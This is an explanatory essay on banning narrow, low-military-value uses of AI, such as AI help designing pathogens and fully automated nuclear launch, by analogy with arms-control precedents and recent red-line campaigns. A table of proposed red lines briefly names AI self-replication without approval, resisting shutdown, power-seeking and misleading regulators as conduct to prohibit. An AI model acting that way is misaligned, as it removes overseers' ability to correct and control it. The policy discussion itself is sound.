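# Banning narrow, low-value uses of AI while general-purpose AI development continues

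## What a narrow AI ban is, and why low military value might make it acceptable

A narrow ban prohibits one use, skill or arrangement of a technology and leaves the rest free. A narrow ban on artificial intelligence (AI) would forbid one thing that people might do with AI, while companies and governments went on developing general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, both civilian and military. The idea comes from arms control. Over the past century and a half, states have agreed to give up a number of weapons, most of which were of little use to them. If some uses of AI are of as little use to armies, states might agree to drop them even while competing hard over the rest.

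The first of two useful test cases is AI help in designing pathogens, the viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease. This help could come from a general chatbot that answers questions about laboratory work, or from a biological design tool, an AI model trained on biological data to predict or generate proteins, genes or genomes. The important measure for policy is uplift, the added success that an AI system gives a user at a harmful task compared with other available help, such as textbooks, search engines and experienced colleagues.

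The other is fully automated nuclear launch, in which a machine would order the firing of nuclear weapons without a human decision. The machine would be part of nuclear command and control, the people, procedures, sensors and networks a state uses to detect an attack, order a nuclear strike and carry it out. A ban on automated launch is in effect a requirement for human control, which means that a person must make a given decision. States disagree on what human control requires in practice.

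A government can want the most capable AI in the world and still not want to use it to develop biological weapons or order nuclear launches. Disease can spread beyond the front line, and *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons* (Watts, 2015), a survey of past attempts to restrain weapons by law, notes that gases and biological aerosols are expensive, slow to take effect and, above all, liable to blow back on the side that releases them. A nuclear-armed state already has people who can order a launch. Letting a machine give the order would save minutes and might guarantee retaliation if an enemy killed the leadership first, but a faulty sensor or bad software could then start a nuclear war. The judgement that each use has little military value is open to dispute, but if it is roughly right, a state could give up either one and keep AI for intelligence analysis, logistics,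 drones and the civilian economy.

Few analysts think a ban on all military AI could work. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls such a ban likely infeasible but holds that states might control specific applications. It compares a rule of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" by late nineteenth-century governments. The scope of that pledge would have been unclear, including whether it stopped civilian railways from carrying troops. AI raises the same difficulty because it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, material or tool can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Yet those governments did try to regulate particular products of industrial chemistry and the combustion engine, and sometimes succeeded.

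### The low-utility argument

Military utility is what a state expects to gain in war or deterrence from having a weapon or using a technology in a certain way. The low-utility argument is that states accept bans on weapons when they lose little by giving them up. It is much older than AI. Crootof's law review article *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) quotes a blunt version from M. W. Royse's 1928 book on aerial bombardment. Royse observed that the Hague peace conferences had left high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes lawful while condemning expanding bullets and "perfectly useless free balloons". He concluded that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

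Scharre and Lamberth divide this into desirability and feasibility, and expect arms control to work best when both are high. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness. A weapon has high military value if it is effective, gives its owner some unique access or capability, or can decide a battle. Horrible weapons include those that cause gruesome wounds, kill civilians along with soldiers, upset the political or social order, or make a crisis more likely to become a war. Automated launch would belong in the last group. Desirability is also the balance between a state's wish to keep a weapon and its wish that its enemies not have it. Scharre and Lamberth regard military value as the most important factor, since states put their own security first.

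The scheme draws on two earlier studies. Watts identifies six properties that make a weapon tolerant of regulation or resistant to it. The first, effectiveness, consists of access (whether the weapon can reach enemies that nothing else can) and dominance (whether it can win the war). Flamethrowers and other incendiaries inflict terrible burns but remain lawful against soldiers, largely because they can reach into bunkers. His main example of dominance is nuclear weapons. The other properties are novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and public notoriety. The record on novelty is mixed, while deployment matters because armies resist giving up weapons they already use. Medical compatibility is whether field hospitals can treat the wounds. Great powers have tried to suppress disruptive weapons since the crossbow, almost always without success.

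Crootof counts a weapons ban as successful only if states both enact it and use the weapon less because of it. She finds eight traits that seem to help: the weapon causes superfluous injury; it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians; it is ineffective; other means can achieve the same military end; the prohibition is clear and narrow; an earlier rule already covers similar weapons; the public and campaigning groups care; and enough states commit themselves, including those that make and use the weapon. She gives some traits more weight than others, and says the superfluous injury argument does little by itself to bring about a ban.

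Scharre and Lamberth report that Watts and Crootof both rank effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. Watts says it may be, but this slightly overstates Crootof's position, since she declines in a footnote to discuss the relative weight of her factors. She does observe that most failed bans involved weapons that were extremely effective and could do what nothing else could at the time.

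That second feature matters a good deal for the two AI cases, because neither use looks like the only means to an end that states care about, with the possible exception of retaliation after a strike that kills the leadership. A state that gives up automated launch can still launch by human order, and one that gives up AI-designed pathogens still has many other weapons. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, were already in service and did things that nothing else could, such as reacting faster than any human. Crootof found that only one of her traits, the strength of the campaign against them, favoured a ban. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, reached a similar verdict by his own criteria, and gave particular weight to the fact that nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be.

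The military value of AI help with pathogens is similarly uncertain. A state that suspects this use is worthless may still prefer to keep the option until it is sure. Military value can also change. Crootof notes that governments were fairly willing to forbid bombing from balloons, but far less willing once they had aeroplanes.

### Why uselessness is not the whole explanation

In their CNAS report, Scharre and Lamberth accept that most successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective, but they call it "oversimplified" to conclude that states will never ban a weapon with military value. Their main example is poison gas. Even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in protective gear, which makes it harder to see, breathe and shoot accurately. If military value were all that mattered, they argue, far more states would use gas. Most don't, because they think the advantage is too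 small to justify the suffering and because they expect the enemy to retaliate with gas. States keep nuclear weapons, which are much more horrible than gas, because they are so much more valuable.

The evidence from gas is mixed because experts disagree about how useful it was. Crootof says that chemical weapons have proved useful in many situations and counts them as an exception to the low-utility rule. Watts says that they never appeared to offer enough advantage to count as effective, which would make them fit the rule. Judging a weapon's value after a ban also risks circularity, because once states have given the weapon up, its absence from later wars makes it easy to say that it was never worth much. A fair test of the low-utility argument would need a judgement made before the ban, which is the only kind available in the AI cases.

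Reciprocity, the fear that an enemy will respond in kind, explains much of the restraint that low military value alone does not. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article by Lamberth and Scharre that updates their report, cites James Morrow's study of compliance with the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. When one side violated those laws, the other almost always did too, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". So a state deciding whether to give up a weapon has to consider not only what it would lose, but also what its rivals will do and whether its own signature would influence them.

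Feasibility, the other half of the scheme, depends on four conditions. States need a clear line between what the agreement allows and what it forbids. They also need to be able to comply, which can be difficult even for states that intend to. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities at the start of the Second World War, but their restraint collapsed after German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. States also need some form of verification, a way to find out whether the others are keeping the agreement. Finally, an agreement is more feasible when fewer states need to cooperate. Nine states have nuclear weapons, whereas laboratories and AI users who might misuse biology exist nearly everywhere.

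States can verify a ban without inspectors. Neither the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas nor the 1899 declaration against expanding bullets had a formal inspection system. Bans without inspections, or norm-only bans, rest on reputation, habit and fear of reprisal. In CNAS's view, states need some way to observe one another's conduct.

Complete prohibitions such as "no gas" have held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. But Watts finds that when armies have already fielded a weapon widely, states will sometimes accept limits on its use while rejecting a ban. Partial rules are therefore easier to sign but harder to keep. A narrow AI ban is a partial rule about AI, and it is most likely to hold if it can be framed as a complete ban on something smaller. "No machine may order a nuclear launch" comes close to that, but a ban on AI help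 with dangerous pathogens that exempts vaccines, treatments and the study of disease is still plainly a partial rule.

Crootof warned that states might sign a ban on autonomous weapons only if it defined them so narrowly that it covered almost nothing. A launch ban that applied only to systems with no human involvement could likewise have little effect if no state intended to build one.

### What a ban can prohibit

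Arms control treaties apply at different stages of a weapon's development and use. Some deny states the underlying technology, some allow the technology but forbid building the weapon, some cap the number of weapons, and some govern their use in war. AI needs slightly different categories because the thing being controlled is often a single piece of software with many abilities. A narrow AI ban can prohibit a skill in a model, a use of the model by a person or state, or a connection between the model and something else.

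A ban on a skill would apply to the model itself. The developer would have to make sure that the model gives no meaningful uplift in pathogen design to anyone, for any reason. Such a ban would work even against people who would ignore a law, but it also has the widest side effects, since much of the knowledge that would help a weapon-maker is also useful to vaccine researchers. A developer could also break the ban unintentionally, because large general-purpose models have capabilities useful for cyber, chemical or biological attacks by default, as Lamberth and Scharre pointed out in 2023. A mistake is hardest to undo with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it.

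A narrow AI ban forbids a particular use of a model but not the model itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already treats germs this way, making an exception for agents with a justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, because it judges an agent or toxin by the purpose for which someone holds it, not by a fixed list. A rule against using AI to design pathogens for hostile purposes could work the same way and would restrict honest scientists very little. Its weakness is that purposes are hard to see, because a laboratory with peaceful aims and one with hostile aims can ask the same model the same question.

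A ban on an arrangement forbids combining things that are each lawful on their own. A state could keep its missiles and its AI models, and could still use the models to read satellite images, as long as it never let a model give the order to fire. A ban on automated launch would naturally take this form, and it seems to restrict the rest of AI very little, but compliance would be hard to check. Lamberth and Scharre give limits on AI in nuclear command and control as their example of a restriction that an adversary probably couldn't observe.

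### When a state would accept a ban

The inequality below helps keep these considerations separate. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and it does not come from any of the authors named above.

Take a state that is deciding whether to join a ban on some use of AI. Let U be what the state gains by keeping the use. Let C be the collateral cost, the valued activity that the ban would hinder although it is not the ban's target. Let R be the harm to the state if others have the use. Let p be the chance that others refrain if there is a ban, and p0 the chance that they refrain without one. Outside the ban, the state enjoys U and expects harm of (1 − p0) × R. Inside it, the state forgoes U, bears C and expects harm of (1 − p) × R. Comparing the two, the state does better to accept when

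(p − p0) × R > U + C

The left side is the protection the ban provides, and the right side is the loss it causes. With R set at 100, three cases give the following results.

| Case | U | C | p0 | p | (p − p0) × R | U + C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, and the ban changes what others do | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10 | 3 | Accept |
| Same ban, high collateral cost | 2 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10 | 17 | Refuse |
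| Low cost, but others would refrain anyway | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | 3 | Not worth having |

U is 2 in every row, meaning the use is nearly worthless to the state, yet the state turns down two of the three bans. It rejects the second because of collateral harm, as might happen if removing dangerous biology from a model also made it useless for medicine. In the third row, the state would sacrifice little but the ban would achieve nothing, as might happen with a launch ban if every nuclear power already avoided automation for its own reasons. The inequality also supports the warning about oversimplification. With the other numbers in the first row unchanged, the state would still gain by accepting the ban at any U below 9, so a ban on a moderately useful weapon can make sense if it changes other states' behavior enough.

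The third row shows a problem with the low-utility argument. A use that is worthless to one army is probably worthless to its rivals, so when U is small, p0 tends to be high and a ban changes little. Bans are most useful where others might pursue a use despite its low military value. Two states might each see little value in automating their launch systems, for example, but automate because each fears that the other is doing so. Pathogens are a clearer case, because the "others" include terrorists and lone criminals, who may want exactly the kind of indiscriminate weapon that a general staff would reject. Their restraint does not depend on reciprocity, and signing a treaty does not by itself change it. To move p for them, a ban would probably have to cover the models that they could use, and bans on a skill cause more collateral harm than other kinds of ban.

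## The case for banning single uses while the technology continues

Supporters of narrow bans point out that states have banned single uses of a technology before while continuing to develop the technology itself. In 1868, a year after Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, a group of mostly European governments gave up exploding rifle bullets, and the manufacture of explosives continued. In 1995 states gave up lasers built to blind people, while their armies went on using lasers to aim and to measure distance. The chemical industry grew for most of a century alongside bans on gas weapons. They argue that governments can likewise restrict AI without stopping it, because the law has usually dealt with something much smaller than a whole technology. Diplomats pick one use that nearly everyone can do without, define it exactly, and leave engineers free to work on other uses.

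Whether this carries over to AI depends a lot on how the ban is worded. In the best-documented of these negotiations, the delegates spent most of their effort on what the ban would not cover.

### Bullets, lasers and fragments

The 1868 agreement began with a bullet that the Russian military produced in 1863, according to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a short introduction to the treaty. The bullet exploded on contact with hard surfaces and was mainly for blowing up ammunition wagons. In 1867 the military modified it to explode on contact with something soft, such as a human body. The Russian government did not want to use the new version or let another country benefit from it, so it proposed a ban.

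The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* banned any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or carried "fulminating or inflammable substances". The ban applied only in wars among its parties and lapsed as soon as a state outside the agreement joined the war. Rifle bullets weighed far less than 400 grams and the lightest artillery shells weighed about that much, so the ban covered explosive bullets and left artillery unaffected. The preamble comes close to putting the low-utility argument into legal language. It states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling men is enough to achieve this, and that weapons that "uselessly aggravate" the suffering of disabled men go too far.

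Within fifty years of the declaration, the 400-gram limit no longer fitted the weapons in use, though the reason for it still made sense. In the First World War, airmen fired much lighter explosive and incendiary rounds at balloons and aircraft, and states came to accept this. The general rule today is narrower and forbids shooting people with bullets that explode inside the body. Lawyers now value the declaration mainly for its preamble, and *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* takes it as agreed that the declaration's importance does not lie in its provisions. An AI ban defined by a number, such as an amount of computing power, could become outdated in the same way.

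Supporters cite the blinding-laser ban more than any other precedent. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) belongs to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which states add a protocol for each kind of weapon. Its four articles work as follows:

- Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only purpose in combat or one of several. It protects the naked eye and the eye behind glasses or contact lenses, and it forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone.
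- Article 2 obliges states to take all feasible precautions, including training, so that their other lasers do not blind people permanently.
- Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment.
- Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes.

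Much of that wording protects lasers that armies wanted to keep. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, describes the negotiations from the perspective of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the ban and employed her as a lawyer. The ICRC had proposed a flat rule against blinding as a method of warfare. Twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke at an early session supported banning the use of lasers to blind, but many wanted wording that protected range-finders and target designators. Britain objected that a later draft would make it restrict ordinary lasers, making its other weapons less accurate. Britain and the United States also feared that a soldier who blinded someone by accident could be charged with a war crime, so the final text places the duty of precaution on the state.

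Delegates also disagreed about the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively" and Britain preferred "primarily", while the American delegates said that it covered a weapon with blinding as only one of its functions. The ICRC persuaded the conference to spell out the American reading. The 20/200 figure was a compromise. An eye specialist told delegates that this scale measures blur, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina, but several governments insisted on a number so that they could tell when someone had broken the rule.

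Dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm the eye, remained legal because the ban on blinding laser weapons covers only permanent blindness. US Army lawyers had already judged dazzling and flash effects lawful, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, but by 1988 it had accepted flash effects, range-finding and incidental blinding as lawful, according to a document in the ICRC's casebook.

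The exemption for optical equipment is the weakest part of the protocol. Campaigners complained at the time that it could excuse a laser whose only real effect was to burn the eye of someone looking through a sight. Doswald-Beck answers that a laser blinds the person holding a pair of binoculars without damaging the binoculars, so nobody could call the injury incidental. Her reading is the sensible one, but a government could still make a case for the other.

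Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the conference dropped the idea. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the protocol has no provision for checking compliance and does not stop states from developing or stockpiling the weapons. Even so, the Pentagon cancelled a hand-held laser programme worth about $250 million little more than a month after the army had awarded the first production contract. Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first prohibition since 1868 of a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle.

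The first protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), from 1980, is a single sentence prohibiting weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. Natalie Nunn, a humanitarian lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) that the rule's strength is that it targets one property engineers can test for and leaves fragmentation weapons in general alone. A mine with some plastic parts is lawful, because plastic fragments are not its main effect. Her article is about autonomous weapons, but one line applies to narrow bans in general: "Ban what should never become normal, regulate the rest." States gave up almost nothing by accepting the fragments rule, since glass shards disable a soldier no better than steel ones and only make the surgeon's job harder.

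### Banning a purpose

A weight limit or an X-ray test works when the forbidden thing is physically different from the permitted one. With chemicals and germs, there is often no such difference. The 1899 Hague declaration on gas still used a physical description, covering projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it, so Germany's defenders could argue that the declaration did not apply.

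The general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 closes gaps of this kind. It treats every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a bomb. The convention also lists specific chemicals, mainly to guide inspections, but a new nerve agent that appears on no list is still illegal from the day someone makes it as a weapon. Inspectors cannot see intentions, but they can measure quantities and question, for example, why a small research laboratory holds tonnes of a nerve agent precursor.

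The Biological Weapons Convention applies the same test to germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". That phrase already covers a pathogen that a model helped to design, and a state that made one for hostile purposes would break the treaty today. A separate AI ban would mainly add rules for the stage when someone has a design but has not yet made anything, or duties for AI developers, who are not parties to the treaty. This is a smaller legal step than it sounds, but the quantity test no longer helps, because a design is a computer file and has no physical quantity that could raise suspicion.

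The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 restricts uses of a technology according to their purpose and effects. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia, hoping that extra rain would make supply routes impassable, but the results were doubtful. The treaty forbids military or other hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe and injure another party. The negotiators recorded that "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" meant months, or about a season. The treaty allows peaceful use, and governments still seed clouds for rain.

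The threshold also leaves smaller hostile uses outside the ban. The convention is a rather weak precedent, because no army seems to have found a way to make the weather a useful weapon, and states would probably have refrained even without a treaty.

### Who is asking for AI bans

Campaigners for AI bans usually call these bans red lines. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an early international list, proposes five lines that no AI system should cross. It came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together leading Chinese and Western scientists.

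The largest campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, opened eighteen months later, at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, and Armangau (2025) reported for Euronews that members of the European Parliament and former heads of state had also signed. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but the Q&A on its French page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, gives examples.

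On the same page, the organisers also argue that red lines are politically feasible because they are a minimum on which even rivals can agree. They point out that states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention at the height of the Cold War, and that the body set up under the Chemical Weapons Convention has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes.

The organisers and the World Economic Forum (2025) both divide their examples into uses (what people may do with AI) and behaviours (what the systems can do). The table shows the two lists side by side. Its last column is inferred from the wording, and neither group claims it.

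| Proposed prohibition | 2024 Beijing list | 2025 campaign's examples | Would general-purpose development stay free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving AI authority over nuclear launch | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | No | Yes | Yes |
| Posing as a human without disclosure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Child abuse imagery and hidden manipulation of minors | No | Yes | Largely |
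| Mass manipulation by AI more persuasive than human experts | No | Yes | Largely |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Only if developers can remove or block the skill |
| Serious cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Only if developers can remove or block the skill |
| Self-copying or self-improvement without human approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systems that people cannot shut down | No | Yes | No |
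| Undue power-seeking, or misleading designers and regulators | Yes | No | No |

Only the upper rows list clearly narrow bans. A rule on self-improvement would govern how companies build their next models, and a rule on shutdown would apply to the design of every system. The Beijing scientists also wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Many people who sign red-line statements see bans on single uses as part of a much wider system of control. The News International article *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes another such mixture, in which the signatories ask for both a ban on AI that exploits children and a pause in the race to superintelligence.

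The follow-up in 2026 has been busy but has produced no agreement. The Global Call for AI Red Lines reports six workshops in five countries, where the same six subjects recurred: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. The campaign's list of examples also includes automated nuclear launch, which is not among those six. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers a related meeting in London in December 2025 that drew more than 140 participants. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, pressed for red lines with independent verification in September.

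Much of the other diplomatic effort has gone into testing and standards. Twenty-two political leaders called for mandatory testing before release and a possible UN institution to set standards in a joint statement that September, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States and China did not sign. Even the scientists' dialogues have moved in this direction. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists the priorities of their fifth session as protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards on the most advanced models and building the capacity to evaluate them.

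On 25 November 2026, about five weeks before the campaign's deadline, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the United States and the European Union objected to the draft, which concerns the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. If governments cannot agree on who should host the discussion, any restrictions they all accept may be weaker than the campaigners hoped.

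### The European Union's prohibited practices

Inside a single legal system, bans of this kind already exist. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in application since February 2025, lists practices that nobody may carry out with AI in the EU, while other parts of the Act allow companies to develop and sell general-purpose models subject to various duties. The prohibited practices include:

- harmful manipulation, and exploiting people's age, disability or poverty;
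- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated ill-treatment;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone;
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or political opinions;
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

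An amending law that took effect in July 2026 extends the prohibitions to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026. A company that carries out a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Supporters see the Act as proof that legislators can ban a use of AI without banning the model behind it. Employers may not use software to rate a worker's performance by reading her mood, but they may use the same software to watch a lorry driver for tiredness. However, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, because member states kept those matters for themselves. An automated launch system would therefore fall outside the Act. Help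 with pathogens is not among the prohibited practices either, although developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce such risks. The EU also has regulators and courts that can punish a company, whereas no authority has similar power over nuclear-armed states. The Act shows that a ban on specific uses can be drafted, but it is little evidence of whether rival states would accept one that covered their armies.

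### Norms or low value

This history fits the low-utility argument, perhaps too well. Laura Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concludes that nothing seems to have shaped arms control agreements more than national interests and strategic concerns. She finds that outright prohibitions in the CCW's protocols mainly cover weapons in which states had shown no military interest, such as blinding lasers.

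The same forum's record on autonomous weapons supports the same conclusion. Delegates settled the laser protocol in a few sessions in 1995, but they have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and the SIPRI yearbook describes a continuing dispute over which types to prohibit and which to restrict. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states voted at the UN in autumn 2026 for negotiations on rules, while five, including the United States, Russia and Israel, voted against. The CCW works by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block a ban. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that CCW members agreed in November to work towards an accord by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding.

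The political scientist Richard Price offers a different explanation of restraint in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Soldiers had condemned crossbows, firearms and submarines as dishonourable or cruel, and then got used to them, but gas never became an ordinary weapon. It was no more obviously useless than other new weapons, and it worked well enough in some wars, such as Italy's in Ethiopia and Iraq's against Iran. Price argues that gas was treated differently because the 1899 declaration had singled it out before anyone had used it on a modern battlefield, so every later use raised a question of legitimacy that a new kind of shell did not. Governments came to treat not using gas as a mark of civilised conduct. Generals who did not expect to be allowed to use it had little reason to train with it or plan for it, and their armies were badly prepared for gas warfare when the Second World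 War began.

This last step matters most for the low-utility argument. If a ban discourages research and training, the weapon stays crude, and its low military value is a result of the ban rather than the reason for it.

*The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald's study of American decisions from 1945 to the Gulf War of 1991, makes a similar argument about a weapon with clear military value. She argues that deterrence cannot fully explain why presidents did not use nuclear weapons after 1945, because some of their enemies could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. She finds that some leaders thought nuclear use was wrong, while others saw the moral objection as an obstacle to overcome. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 record President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreeing that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They probably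 would not have said this if they had held back only because they thought the weapons were useless.

Defenders of the low-utility argument can answer that nuclear weapons also had limited military value in the same cases. In 1967, scientists advising the Pentagon studied the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam and concluded that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage. In 1991 Colin Powell, the most senior American military officer, had his staff look at nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. He later wrote that seriously damaging one armoured division dispersed in the desert would have taken a considerable number of weapons. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested the taboo on the American public with a story about a terrorist laboratory. Few respondents preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was just as likely to succeed, but about half did when the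 nuclear option was much more effective. Leaders may feel the taboo more strongly than voters do, but the result suggests that the taboo weakens as the military advantage grows.

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines gives this reply some support. The treaty had strong moral force, but according to Nunn's Lieber Institute article, several European states announced or pursued withdrawal in 2025, when they feared for their security and mines looked useful again.

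The laser ban is a fairer test than most because Arkin recorded what officials thought before and during the negotiations. By 1992 the US Army, the Marine Corps and the special operations command had drawn up requirements for small laser weapons. In January 1995 an American delegate opposed a protocol because it might cause trouble for legitimate lasers. Over the following months Human Rights Watch exposed ten American programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon. By September a senior defence official was saying there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people.

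So Bruun's claim that states had no military interest in these weapons is too strong, and some of the weapons' apparent uselessness seems to date from the change of policy. But the official American objection was about the ban's side effects, and the final wording removed most of them. The cancelled laser rifle's stated main task was jamming optical equipment, which the protocol still allows lasers to do. Armies gave up the freedom to build a weapon for burning retinas, when they already had other ways to stop a soldier. The low-utility argument is more convincing when the value of the forbidden use is measured against everything the ban still permits.

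The two explanations can apply at different stages of a ban. Price himself thinks that delegates in 1899 accepted the gas declaration partly because they saw little at stake. Low value can get a ban adopted, and a norm can then help hold it in place after the weapon improves. This sequence favours early bans, before a use has proved itself or an army has come to depend on it. A norm can also grow without an initial ban, as the nuclear taboo did, and that taboo has restrained use while leaving the arsenals in place.

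The existing stigma against biological weapons would extend to AI help in making them. Automated nuclear launch, by contrast, has no taboo of its own yet. The taboo that Tannenwald describes might extend to it, but that taboo is against using nuclear weapons at all, and it is not clear that people who are horrified by a nuclear strike care as much about whether a person or a machine gave the order.

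## The case that narrow bans are the wrong instrument

Opponents of narrow bans object to the remedy, but few publicly defend the uses it would forbid, such as letting a machine start a nuclear war or a chatbot help someone make a plague. Some opponents doubt that rival governments will agree to anything that would change their behavior. Others would rather control access to the laboratory supplies that weapon-makers need than restrict AI models. The most worried critics want limits on general-purpose AI itself, and think that banning one or two uses would not reduce the main danger.

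### Whether rivals would agree

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), James Lewis dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". He wrote the article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, after American researchers had used AI to design new viruses. The viruses attack only bacteria, but the news led to new demands for international rules.

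Lewis argues that Cold War arms control was possible because American and Soviet leaders had a common reason to negotiate. They remembered the Second World War, and the Cuban missile crisis made them fear another. An agreement on AI would need a similar shared sense of threat, and governments would also have to agree that the threat calls for joint action. Lewis finds Russia's thinking on this unclear and China apparently confident that it can manage the risk without pausing development.

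He would keep any talks small, because each additional participant makes agreement harder. He would therefore not start at the United Nations, and even talks between Washington and Beijing would attract Russia, Europe and perhaps India. He also does not want technology executives to take part as the equals of states, which "risks turning negotiations into seminars".

Lewis thinks that an agreement without China would have limited value, but that China might join talks to slow the United States down. He recalls that in past negotiations on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

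Biology makes all this harder because so much of the equipment is dual-use. Officials once even considered restrictions on breweries. Judging a site from a distance is unreliable too: in 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. (Lewis says biological weapons, although American officials at the time spoke of nerve gas.)

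Finally, Lewis writes that biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use", because they are unpredictable, difficult to deploy and liable to infect the attacker. AI makes sophisticated ones easier to design but leaves those problems unchanged. He would therefore add to existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention, since he thinks AI is not itself a weapon. If governments wanted something separate, he thinks presidents could make a pledge, or negotiators could set performance thresholds like those of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of governments that restricts exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

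Lewis wrongly claims that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. His political argument is stronger, though events since August have complicated it.

Governments have shown more interest than Lewis allows. In September 2025, President Trump promised at the UN to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, as Fluegel (2025) notes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. In September 2026, less than four weeks after Lewis's article, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a formal dialogue on AI, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. Yang (2026) writes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that this channel is for now essentially an open line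 between the American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, with no standing technical staff.

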